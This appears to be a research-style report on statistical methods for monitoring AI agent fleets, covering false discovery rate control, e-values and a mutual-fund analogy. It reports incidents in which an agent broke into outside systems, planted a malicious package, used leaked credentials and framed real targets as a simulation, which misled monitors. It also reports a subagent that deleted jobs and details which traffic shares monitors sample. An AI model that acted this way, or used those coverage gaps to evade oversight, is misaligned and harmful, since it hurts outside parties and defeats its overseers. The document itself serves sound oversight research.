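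These figures hold only if a monitor's error rates are the same in a real fleet as in the test, and there are reasons to expect both higher and lower rates. The harmless cases in a benchmark are often harder to tell apart from violations than ordinary work is, because researchers pair them with violations on the same task. Most of what agents do looks nothing like a violation, so a monitor should wrongly flag less of it. Anthropic's two internal monitors each flagged about 1% of the traffic they checked in April 2026, well below the false positive rates that Zhang and colleagues measured.

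But the violations in a benchmark can be easier to detect than real ones. Zhang and colleagues used only runs on which two judges, a program and a language model, agreed, and they left out runs in which the agent attempted something unsafe without completing it. Real fleets contain plenty of such borderline runs. The agents in the test were also older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and a more capable agent might do harm less obviously.

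Benchmarks can also miss strange errors on trivial input. One forum report describes a detector that flagged an empty file as scheming. A carefully paired test is unlikely to reveal such an error, because its harmless cases are full responses. Yang and colleagues, for instance, dropped question-answering cases whose last reply was shorter than ten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Agents produce many empty files, failed commands and one-word replies, and checking a monitor on a few hundred of them takes little effort.

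The base rate also depends on what a company is looking for. In spring 2026 Anthropic reviewed its training environments and flagged more than 10% for faults such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. At a base rate of 10%, 58% of the flags from a monitor with the tuned rules' error rates would be correct.

### A search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts came after a smaller scan in July 2026. That scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, but it missed the transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Its staff noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

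The July scan never gave those transcripts to a monitor, so a more accurate monitor would not have closed the gap. Benchmarks measure how often a monitor misses violations in the runs it reads, so they don't count violations in runs it never receives.

Anthropic then ran a much wider search, covering 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as those from training environments, many tests unrelated to security, and subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). The first stage of the search passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude, which found no other incidents as severe as the four already known.

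A search of this size is possible only with an automated second stage. If Claude had wrongly flagged 0.1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had about 9,200 to read. At the pace of Anthropic's internal reviewers, about 50 a week, that would have taken three and a half years.

The result is reassuring about one kind of incident, in which a model attacks an outside system over the internet. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one run for every 69 million transcripts searched. This is not a base rate for misconduct, because the count excluded milder misconduct and many of the agents had no chance to reach the internet. The first stage would also have discarded a transcript in which an agent quietly sabotaged a local file, unless the transcript contained a web address or some other sign of internet access.

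Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check. Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the search, and even a search that missed 30% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time. A later section covers better ways to estimate how many violations a search has missed.

### When the agent's reasoning misleads the monitor

In the most serious of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise. Its instructions wrongly said it had no internet access. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described all this as a simulation.

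Anthropic later tested several safeguards on the three incidents from July. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The filters against hacking in Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three incidents, and the filters that check autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. New offline monitors, which read an agent's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage and extreme recklessness, caught the other two incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated and real harm as impossible.

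Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude seemed to think its targets were part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, it concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence that they weren't. The company wrote that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

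In one experiment, investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions from the incident, without anything that came before. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic was studying the model's reasoning, not testing a monitor, but the result suggests that a company could run one monitor on the full record and another on only the actions and results, then look closely at runs where they disagree. Removing the reasoning from all monitoring would lose useful evidence, because agents often write down what they are doing.

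All of these safeguards had the advantage of hindsight. Three incidents are also too few to estimate a miss rate, even if the monitors had caught every one. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not predict the incidents. The company says it had never tried a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and had no solution within the permitted area.

When Anthropic built such an exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In July, Anthropic had put the rate of certain violations by Opus 5 at below 0.01% of monitored completions. The behaviours are not identical, but the gap shows how an average over a whole fleet can hide violations that are common in one unusual situation. A company that sorts its runs by situation has a much better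 chance of finding them.

### How much traffic the monitors read

The security blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists how much of the company's internal traffic its offline monitors sampled. The last column here gives the number of separate violations at which the monitor would have a 95% chance of reading at least one, if it picked completions at random:

| Traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled | Violations needed |
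|---|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning from common agent software | The agent's output | All | 1 |
| Impactful actions by common coding agents | Input and output | 25% | 11 |
| Other completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The agent's output | 5% | 59 |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Input and output | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | Input and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | About 15,000 |

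According to the commentary, roughly half of the text from agent software at some point reached the monitor that reads both input and output. A METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking this system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

According to the same commentary, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. The main incident was the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, in which Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions. A monitor that randomly sampled 0.2% of actions would have had about a 3% chance of reading at least one of those 17.

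This probably understates the chance of noticing a bad run, because an agent's input includes the history of its earlier steps. If a run continued for 500 completions after a violation, a monitor that read the input and output of 0.2% of completions would have a 63% chance of reading at least one with the violation in its history. It would still need to spot the violation in a very long record. A company that has to sample can therefore improve its chances by choosing whole runs, or completions near the end of long ones, instead of sampling evenly.

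Anthropic's argument that it would notice serious misbehaviour depends on how much traffic it checks. In the blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz summarises part of the argument as a claim that a model would have to think about doing harm so often that the company would catch it at least once. This is plausible if all traffic is checked, even with an imperfect monitor. If a monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each violation, ten attempts would all escape it only about 0.1% of the time. If the same monitor checked only a 0.2% sample of completions, and each attempt were in a separate completion, all ten would escape 99% of the time.

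thezvi raises two objections. One is that the dangerous kind of misalignment might look much like the milder kinds that companies already detect and tolerate, so catching it once might not lead anybody to act. The other concerns the July scan. He points out that about 141,000 runs had unintended internet access, three of which led to real break-ins, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic says only that it believed Claude *could* have obtained access in those runs, but the objection holds for the break-ins themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that its earlier monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk tests live, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

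The sampling rates are as of mid-July. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models, so its monitoring should now cover more violations.

### Incidents that came to light in other ways

Some incidents are discovered through the damage they cause. The commentary on the August report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was not logging or monitoring this employee's AI use. Because of old instructions that nobody had revised, the agent started subagents with their permission checks turned off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and people noticed that the jobs were missing.

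Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied data instead of deleting jobs, Anthropic might never have found out. Incidents discovered through damage are therefore better evidence about clumsy agents than about careful ones.

A monitoring failure can also make traffic look clean. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who rated Claude's answers used it without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. This affected about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later ran another classifier over the transcripts it had kept. The classifier flagged 62, apart from deliberate safety tests, and the company found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. These requests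 came from people, not agents, but the same fault in an agent monitor would produce a year of zero flags. Companies can guard against this by regularly feeding a monitor known violations and checking that it flags them.

Public reports offer evidence that doesn't depend on a company's monitors. One study found 698 scheming-related incidents in 183,420 public posts, about 0.4%. Such a collection can show what kinds of misconduct users run into, including kinds that no benchmark contains, but not how often they happen, because the study counted posts rather than agent runs. People are also more likely to post about an agent that does something dramatic than one that works normally, and they can't post about deception they never notice.

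## How can false alarms be held to a chosen share of all flags?

An operator who sets a fixed threshold chooses what share of ordinary runs the monitor will flag. The share of flags that are false then depends on the number of violations, which nobody knows. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) describes a procedure in which the operator instead chooses the largest acceptable FDR, say 10%, and the p-values determine the threshold.

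### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

For $m$ cases and a target of $q$, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the case at rank $i$ a limit of $q \times i / m$.
3. Find the highest rank at which the p-value is no larger than its limit.
4. Flag the case at that rank and every case ranked ahead of it.

Here is the procedure on ten cases with a target of 10%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
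|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.06 | No |
| 7 | 0.2 | 0.07 | No |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.08 | No |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.09 | No |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.10 | No |

The procedure flags five cases. The Bonferroni correction, an older, stricter method, applies the rank 1 limit of 0.1/10 = 0.01 to every case. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%, but flags only three cases. With no correction, an operator would flag all six cases with p-values up to 0.1.

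Step 3 finds the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, so the procedure can flag a case whose p-value is above its own limit. If the fourth p-value were 0.0405, it would be above its limit of 0.04, but the procedure would still flag that case because the fifth p-value is within its limit.

The limits come from estimating what share of the flags are false alarms. If all ten cases were ordinary, a threshold of 0.041 would produce 10 × 0.041 = 0.41 false alarms on average, or about 8% of five flags. Including the sixth case would raise the threshold to 0.09 and the expected false alarms to 0.9, or 15% of six flags. The procedure picks the longest list of flags for which the estimated share stays within the target.

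Benjamini and Hochberg proved that if the p-values are independent, the FDR is at most $\pi_0 q$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of tested cases that are ordinary. The guarantee also holds under some kinds of positive correlation. Bates and colleagues showed that these include the correlation between conformal p-values computed from the same reference runs.

The paper's example was a trial that made 15 comparisons between two heart attack treatments. With a 5% limit, Bonferroni kept three of the differences. The new procedure also kept a fourth, fewer in-hospital deaths among patients on one of the treatments.

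### One hundred thousand runs

With 100,000 runs and a target of 10%, the limit at rank 1 is 0.1/100,000, so a lone violation needs a p-value of one in a million or less to be flagged.

With 9,999 reference runs, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 10,000. The limit reaches that value only at rank 100, so the procedure flags nothing unless at least 100 runs tie there or a larger group falls at or below a slightly higher p-value, such as 200 runs at 2 in 10,000 or less. In the example with ten violations, even if all ten had the smallest p-value, only about 20 runs would tie there, and the procedure would flag none of them. A reviewer would probably welcome a list of 20 runs of which half were violations, but a 10% target rules it out. A 50% target would need only 20 tied runs. A later section discusses whether a company should want a low FDR at all.

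More reference runs would help only up to a point. Even with arbitrarily fine p-values, under the bell-curve model from the first section, the procedure would find about 1.5 of the week's ten violations on average. In roughly a quarter of weeks it would find none.

The procedure works better on configurations, because there are fewer of them and each one's flag count combines many runs. With 5,000 configurations that average 10 flags each, the procedure would pick out a single bad one only if it had at least 26 flags. It would pick out the configuration with 22 flags only if at least 35 configurations had 22 or more, because chance alone would produce about 3.5 such configurations, which is 10% of 35.

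### What a 10% rate promises

False discovery rate (FDR) control holds false alarms to a chosen share of flags on average, which keeps the list as a whole worth reading, but it gives a much weaker guarantee about any single week or flag.

If a company's agents never commit violations, the procedure will still flag something in up to 10% of weeks, and all of those flags will be false. Weeks without flags count as having a false share of zero, so the average over all weeks is at most 10% and the guarantee holds. Benjamini and Hochberg considered controlling the false share only in weeks with flags, but pointed out that no procedure can do this, because that share is always 100% when every case is ordinary.

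When violations are rare, most weeks have few flags or none, so the share of flags that are false varies widely from week to week. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2016) therefore also develops methods that limit the probability that this share exceeds a chosen level.

An FDR of 10% also doesn't mean that each flag has a 10% chance of being false. The runs with the most extreme scores are more likely to be violations than those that barely reached the threshold. The *local false discovery rate* is the probability that a case with exactly the score $s$ is ordinary:

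$$\text{lfdr}(s) = \frac{\pi_0 f_0(s)}{\pi_0 f_0(s) + (1 - \pi_0) f_1(s)}$$

Here $f_0(s)$ is how common the score $s$ is among ordinary cases, and $f_1(s)$ is how common it is among violations. In the bell-curve model, at the threshold where 10% of flags are false, a run that just reaches it has a 26% chance of being ordinary. That chance rises to 58% at the looser threshold where 28% of flags are false.

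If a flag has consequences, such as suspending a customer's agent, the decision about the last run on the list should depend on the local rate for that run. The FDR of the whole list makes the evidence against that run look stronger than it is. *The edge of discovery* (2022) develops a way to control the local rate for the last item on such a list. The formula is hard to apply to agents because a company has few confirmed violations from which to estimate $f_1$, the distribution of their scores.

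### Why not run the procedure every day?

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs all the p-values at once, but agents run continuously, and a company may want to stop a bad one within minutes.

Suppose the company applies the procedure to each day's runs separately, with a target of 10%. On a day without violations, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%. Suppose also that violations happen on only ten days of the year, one on each, and the monitor catches them all. About 35 of the other 355 days will have false alarms. More than three quarters of the year's flags will then be false, even though the procedure met its target every day.

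The company could instead pool all runs since January and repeat the procedure each night. As the total grows, the limit for a lone violation gets stricter, from one in a million after 100,000 runs to one in ten million after a million runs. A run flagged in January might lose its flag by March, after somebody has already shut down an agent because of it.

Testing the same configuration repeatedly also increases the chance of a false alarm. A standard test with a 5% false positive rate, repeated after each of ten equal batches of data, raises a false alarm at some point about 19% of the time. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains that an ordinary p-value assumes the investigator fixed the amount of data in advance, so checking the results as data arrive invalidates it.

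### Spending and earning a budget

*Online* methods decide about each case as it arrives, without knowing how many more will follow. *Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) proposed treating the tolerance for false alarms as a budget, called alpha-wealth. Each test uses part of the budget, and a more lenient threshold uses more. Each flag adds some back. If the budget reaches zero, the method can't flag anything else. The method controls the expected number of false alarms divided by the expected number of flags, which is closely related to the FDR.

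Javanmard and Montanari proved that a broad class of such rules controls the FDR as defined earlier, at every point in the sequence, if the p-values are independent. Their best-known rule is LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". One version sets the threshold for test $t$ at

$$\alpha_t = \gamma_t W_0 + (\alpha - W_0) \sum_{j:\, \tau_j < t} \gamma_{t - \tau_j}$$

where $\alpha$ is the target FDR, $W_0$ is the starting budget, and $\tau_1, \tau_2, \dots$ are the positions of the earlier flags. The $\gamma$ values are shrinking fractions that add up to 1, and they spread each sum over all future tests. In a common choice, the first three are 5.4%, 1.2% and 1.0%.

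Sargsyan gives an example with a 5% target and a starting budget of 0.005, so that each flag earns 0.045:

| Test | p-value | Threshold | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

The first threshold is 5.4% of 0.005. The first flag then makes another 0.045 available, and 5.4% of that goes to the next test, so the second threshold is about nine times as high. Without another flag, the threshold drops to 0.00057 for the third test. A fixed 5% threshold would have flagged the second test as well.

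The rule can allow larger thresholds after a flag because of how the FDR is calculated. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) explains that the sum of all the thresholds used so far is an upper estimate of the number of false alarms. Dividing this sum by the number of flags gives an estimate of the FDR, so each new flag lets the sum grow by another $\alpha$ while the ratio stays within the target. The paper uses this argument to show that LORD can safely add the full $\alpha$ to the total available for thresholds for every flag after the first, which makes it more powerful.

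Sargsyan built LORD into software for AI systems that test scientific hypotheses, so that the software can't run a test without updating the budget. In the simulation of two thousand hypotheses, a fixed threshold gave an FDR of 41%, while LORD kept the FDR near 1%, below the 5% target. Sargsyan also wrote a computer-checked proof that LORD controls the version of the FDR that Foster and Stine used.

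*SAFFRON* (Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues, 2018) is designed to waste less of the budget than LORD, which deducts from it for every test even though only tests of ordinary cases can produce false alarms. SAFFRON estimates how much of the budget went to ordinary cases. With the usual settings, it deducts double for a test whose p-value is above 0.5 and nothing for the rest. An ordinary case has a p-value above 0.5 half the time, so the deductions for ordinary cases are right on average, while most real anomalies use none of the budget. This saves a lot if many of the tested cases are anomalies, but almost nothing in a fleet where nearly every run is ordinary.

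### After a long quiet period

All these rules become stricter when they go a long time without a flag. Suppose LORD has a 10% target, flags one run at the very start, and then sees only ordinary runs:

| Ordinary runs since the flag | Largest p-value that would get a flag |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 260,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33 million |

By the end of the table, the threshold is about thirty times as strict as the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for a lone violation in a batch of 100,000. With 9,999 reference runs, the threshold would fall below the smallest possible p-value long before that, after about 40 ordinary runs, and the monitor could never flag anything again. A company with 100,000 runs a week would reach that point in about four minutes.

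Ramdas, Yang and colleagues call this "alpha-death". They also describe the opposite problem, "piggybacking", in which a burst of correct flags adds so much to the budget that the thresholds become too loose. If a faulty release caused hundreds of violations and the company then fixed it, the enlarged budget could lead to a string of false alarms about well-behaved agents.

They address both problems by making each flag count for a little less with every new test, for example 1% less, so the budget gained from an old outbreak shrinks over time. If the budget gets too low, the rule stops testing for a while and then restarts. In *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021) object that the rule would miss even the most extreme anomaly while paused, and that nobody had proved the guarantee still holds after a restart.

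A discounted version of LORD never pauses, and its threshold never falls below $\alpha \eta (1 - \delta)$. Here $\delta$ is the discount factor (0.99 if flags lose 1% of their weight per test), and $\eta$ is a constant added to the number of flags when calculating the false share. In simulations with very rare anomalies, the standard rules detected almost none of them, while the discounted rules detected a substantial fraction but had a larger share of false alarms.

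That drawback could be very large for a fleet of agents. With a 10% target, $\eta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.99$, the minimum threshold is 0.001, which means at least 100 false alarms in a week of 100,000 runs. Under the bell-curve model there would be about seven true alarms, so more than 90% of flags would be false. The method's guarantee would still hold, because it covers the discounted false share at any given moment. That share is close to zero at most moments because there has been no recent flag.

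A longer memory makes the minimum stricter. With $\delta = 0.99999$, the minimum is one in a million, which is also the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for a lone violation among 100,000 runs. Rebjock and colleagues found that their rules trade missed anomalies against false alarms about as well as a fixed threshold does. The rules have the advantage that an operator can set a target without labelled examples. On real server measurements, where about 4% of time points were anomalous, neither the standard nor the discounted rules kept the ordinary FDR very close to the target, although they did better on the discounted FDR.

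A company can catch more violations with the same budget if it knows where they are likely. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues let each test carry a weight, which must be set before the test's p-value is known. Runs with access to customer databases, for example, could get a p-value threshold five times the usual one. A flag on a heavily weighted run adds less to the budget, which stops the company from giving every run a high weight.

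### Betting against a configuration

Online rules handle a stream of new cases, but a configuration is a single case whose evidence keeps accumulating. *E-values* let an investigator check it every day and act once the evidence is strong enough.

Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, define an e-value as a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against it. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

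Suppose the monitor usually flags 0.5% of runs, and an investigator suspects that one configuration has twice that rate. The investigator starts with one dollar and bets it all on each run. A flagged run doubles the money, since flags would be twice as common at the suspected rate. An unflagged run multiplies it by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. If the configuration is ordinary, the average result of each bet is

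$$0.005 \times 2 + 0.995 \times \frac{0.99}{0.995} = 1$$

so the investigator can't expect to profit. After 2,000 runs with the usual 10 flags, the dollar has shrunk to about 5 cents. After 2,000 runs with 22 flags, it has grown to about $197, and the e-value is 197.

A running total of this kind is called an *e-process*. By Ville's inequality, an ordinary configuration's e-process has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, and at most a 0.5% chance of ever reaching 200. These limits hold no matter how often the investigator checks the total. But the investigator has to decide how to bet before seeing the runs. If the suspected rate is chosen to fit flags already counted, the limits are no longer guaranteed.

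Being able to check an e-value at any time makes the result less significant than that of a one-off test. For the same 22 flags, the e-value of 197 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, while the one-off Poisson test gave 0.0007. But e-values are easier to update. An investigator with an e-value of 3 from last week can keep multiplying it as this week's data arrive, whereas a p-value of 0.1 from last week is hard to reuse.

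Wang and Ramdas apply the idea to financial traders. If a trader has no skill and the risk-free return is zero, a dollar invested with that trader will be worth at most a dollar on average. The trader's cumulative return is therefore an e-value, even if the strategy changes every month in response to the market.

### Checking thousands of configurations at any time

Wang and Ramdas adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to e-values and called the result *e-BH*. It sorts $K$ cases from the largest e-value to the smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$, and flags the first $k$ cases. They proved that it keeps the FDR at or below $\alpha$ however the e-values depend on one another, a guarantee the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure lacks for p-values. The guarantee could be valuable when configurations share a monitor, as a later section explains.

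With 5,000 configurations and a 10% target, a lone bad configuration needs an e-value of 50,000. With the bets described above, that takes 30 flags in 2,000 runs, compared with 26 for the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. A configuration whose true flag rate is twice the usual rate would reach that e-value after roughly 5,600 runs. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024), by Lee and Ren, reports that e-BH often produces an FDR far below its target, so it misses cases it could have flagged, and offers a way to catch some of them.

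According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), an investigator can apply e-BH to a set of e-processes at any moment, even one chosen by looking at the data, and the FDR guarantee still holds. But flags can disappear later. Suppose there are two configurations and the FDR target is 10%. e-BH flags both if each has an e-value of at least 10, but it flags only one if that one's e-value is at least 20 and the other's is below 10. If both e-values are 12, both configurations are flagged. If one then falls to 9 after a few quiet days, both lose their flags, even though the other is still at 12.

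Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that collecting more data should never make an investigator lose a flag. Using the highest e-value each configuration has ever reached would prevent such losses, but it can break the FDR guarantee. They constructed an example in which the FDR is about 1.08 times the target. With a 10% target, that would be an FDR of about 10.8%, which most companies could accept, but one example doesn't show how much higher the FDR can go.

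The guarantee returns if the investigator first shrinks each highest value with a suitable formula. One that Tavyrikov and colleagues tested takes the square root and subtracts 1. With it, a lone configuration among 5,000 would need a peak of about 2.5 billion to be flagged, instead of 50,000. Another formula would require about 13 million. In their simulations with 200 hypotheses, the adjustment noticeably reduced power, and the unadjusted highest values kept the share of false alarms below the target even without a guarantee. The unadjusted values seem a reasonable choice for a company that mainly uses flags to decide what to read, but the adjusted values are easier to defend if a flag automatically shuts something down.

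### Uses with language models and agents

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to language models. *E-valuator* (2025), by Sadhuka and colleagues, monitors an agent during a run. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes it, another model scores after every step how likely the run is to end in a correct result. The method then divides how probable the scores so far would be in runs that fail by how probable they would be in runs that succeed. This ratio is an e-process, so raising an alarm when it reaches 20 stops at most 5% of successful runs, however many steps they take. The three-verdict rule that Zhang and colleagues used becomes more likely to flag an ordinary run as the run gets longer, and this method would solve that problem.

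The guarantee is exact only if the two probabilities are known. In practice, the developers must estimate them from past runs, so the guarantee holds only with high probability over the runs they happened to collect. *E-valuator* looks for wrong answers, which are plentiful, but to look for scheming in the same way, a company would need enough transcripts of real scheming to learn how they score.

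The 5% applies to each successful run separately, so 100,000 of them could still produce up to 5,000 false alarms. Applying e-BH to the runs' e-values would control the false discovery rate, but with a 10% target, a lone violation among 100,000 runs would need an e-value of at least a million to be flagged.

Other work is less closely related to monitoring a fleet. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values for audits in which the auditor picks each new test after seeing the earlier results, much as an investigator does when probing a suspicious configuration. *FissionGuard* (2026) controls the FDR when testing which parts of a text carry a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks it as machine-written. *e-GAI* (2025) uses e-values to build online rules like LORD and SAFFRON, and these rules could suit a stream of runs whose scores are correlated.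 None of these papers tests FDR control on violations by agents in real use. The calculations here for 100,000 runs and 5,000 configurations therefore indicate what the methods would require, but a company would have to test how they perform on its own traffic.

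## What would the fleet look like if every difference were luck?

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs a p-value for each configuration, and e-BH needs an e-value. Another approach simulates the whole fleet repeatedly as it would look if no configuration were worse than any other, then compares the real fleet with the simulated ones. Finance researchers developed this approach to test whether star fund managers have skill, and two well-known studies reached very different conclusions from similar data.

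### What counts as beating the market

A fund that holds risky shares will usually beat the market in a good year, whether or not its manager can pick stocks. Researchers therefore look at *alpha*, the part of a fund's return that its exposure to the market doesn't explain. In the simplest version, they fit this equation to the fund's monthly returns:

$$r_{i,t} = \alpha_i + b_i\, m_t + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

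Here $r_{i,t}$ is the return of fund $i$ in month $t$ and $m_t$ is the market's return, both measured above the interest on short-term government bills. The slope $b_i$ measures how strongly the fund moves with the market. Alpha, $\alpha_i$, is the steady amount the fund earns beyond that, and the residual, $\varepsilon_{i,t}$, is the unexplained rise or fall in a particular month. If the market earned 8% more than bills in a year and a fund with a slope of 1.2 earned 11% more, the market explains 9.6 percentage points of the fund's return and alpha is the other 1.4. Researchers usually add terms for small companies, cheap companies and stocks that have recently done well, because a fund can buy these by following simple rules.

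Teaching notes by the economist John Cochrane give a quick way to estimate the noise in alpha. If returns vary by $\sigma$ from month to month, luck alone spreads the averages of different funds by about $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ months. With monthly residuals of 2% and five years of data, this spread is about 3.1% a year. If luck followed a bell curve, about 41 of 1,788 funds with a true alpha of zero would appear to beat the market by more than 6.2% a year.

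### A world without skill

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, a working paper that a journal published in 2006, estimated how many high alphas luck would produce. They used a *bootstrap*, a method that makes artificial data by drawing repeatedly from real data:

1. Estimate each fund's alpha, slopes and monthly residuals.
2. Set alpha to zero and keep everything else.
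3. Draw residuals at random from the fund's own record, putting each one back before the next draw, until there are as many as the fund had months.
4. Add these residuals to the returns that the slopes predict. This gives an artificial history for a fund that takes the same risks but has a true alpha of zero.
5. Estimate alpha from the artificial history. It will rarely be exactly zero, because some draws contain more good months than bad ones.
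6. Do this for every fund, rank the results, and repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times.

The result is a *luck distribution* for each rank. The researchers compared the best real fund with the 1,000 best artificial funds, the second best with the 1,000 second-best ones, and so on. They used artificial funds instead of a simpler bell curve because the alphas of 48% of the funds didn't fit one, and because the funds differed widely in risk, which changes how extreme the luckiest results can be.

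Most of the tests ranked funds by the *t-statistic*, which is alpha divided by its standard error (the typical size of its estimation error). Young funds and funds that take big risks often have extreme alphas by chance, and dividing by the standard error keeps them from filling the top places.

The main sample was 1,788 US share funds with at least 60 months of returns between 1975 and 2002. Luck alone would have given nine of them an alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 achieved it. Kosowski and colleagues concluded that a substantial minority of managers pick shares well enough to more than cover their costs. The comparison suggests that about 20 of the 29 had real skill, but it doesn't show which ones.

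A high rank was not enough to rule out luck. The fifth-highest alpha, 1.3% a month, was larger than luck would usually produce in fifth place (p = 0.02). The second-highest alpha was larger still, but not unusual for second place.

### The same months for every fund

Drawing each fund's residuals separately removes an important kind of luck, the luck that funds share. Suppose 100 funds own shares in the same oil company, and a string of good months for the company gives all 100 a high alpha. If we draw months separately for each fund, the good oil months rarely coincide. The simulations then almost never contain 100 lucky funds at once, so the real cluster looks like skill.

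Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, kept this shared luck by drawing whole months. They subtracted each of 3,156 funds' estimated alpha from its returns, then ran 10,000 simulations. Each simulation picked 273 months at random, with repeats, from January 1984 to September 2006, and used the same months for every fund and for the market, so a good month for oil helped all the oil funds whenever it was drawn.

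After costs, there was little evidence of skill. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year, yet in about 90% of simulations the fund at that rank had a higher t-statistic than the real one. The simulations set every fund's true alpha after costs to zero, which assumes managers with just enough skill to cover their fund's expenses, and most real managers fell short of that. Only the top 3% or so of funds did about as well as their simulated counterparts, and even those fell behind once the model allowed for the returns from holding recent winning stocks. Before expenses, there were signs of both good and bad managers.

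Fama and French also investigated why their results differed from those of Kosowski and colleagues. The last column of this table gives the share of simulations in which the fund at the 95th percentile did worse than the real one, so a high figure is evidence of skill:

| How the simulation draws months | Funds included | Period | Simulations below the real result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each fund | At least 60 months of returns | 1975–2002 | Over 99% |
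| Same months for all | At least 60 months of returns | 1975–2002 | 82% |
| Same months for all | At least 8 months, after reaching $5 million | 1975–2002 | 68% |
| Same months for all | At least 8 months, after reaching $5 million | 1984–2006 | 24% |

All three changes weakened the evidence for skill, and the change of period had the largest effect. Riley (2021), in *Can Mutual Fund Stars Still Pick Stocks?*, repeated the original method and got similar results for 1975 to 2002, but found no skill beyond costs from 2003 to 2017.

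The effect of shared luck is harder to settle. Kosowski and colleagues also drew residuals from the same months for all funds and reported almost identical results. The residuals of different funds were only weakly correlated, at 0.09 on average. Fama and French object that this version still didn't draw the market's returns together with the funds', so it missed months in which both were unusually volatile. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues compared methods on UK funds in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (2017) and found that using the same months widened the range of results that luck could explain.

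In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) tested both methods on artificial data in which they knew which funds had skill. When no fund had skill, the separate draws should have produced false findings of skill 5% of the time, but the rate was 8.5% to 23.2%, depending on the rank tested.

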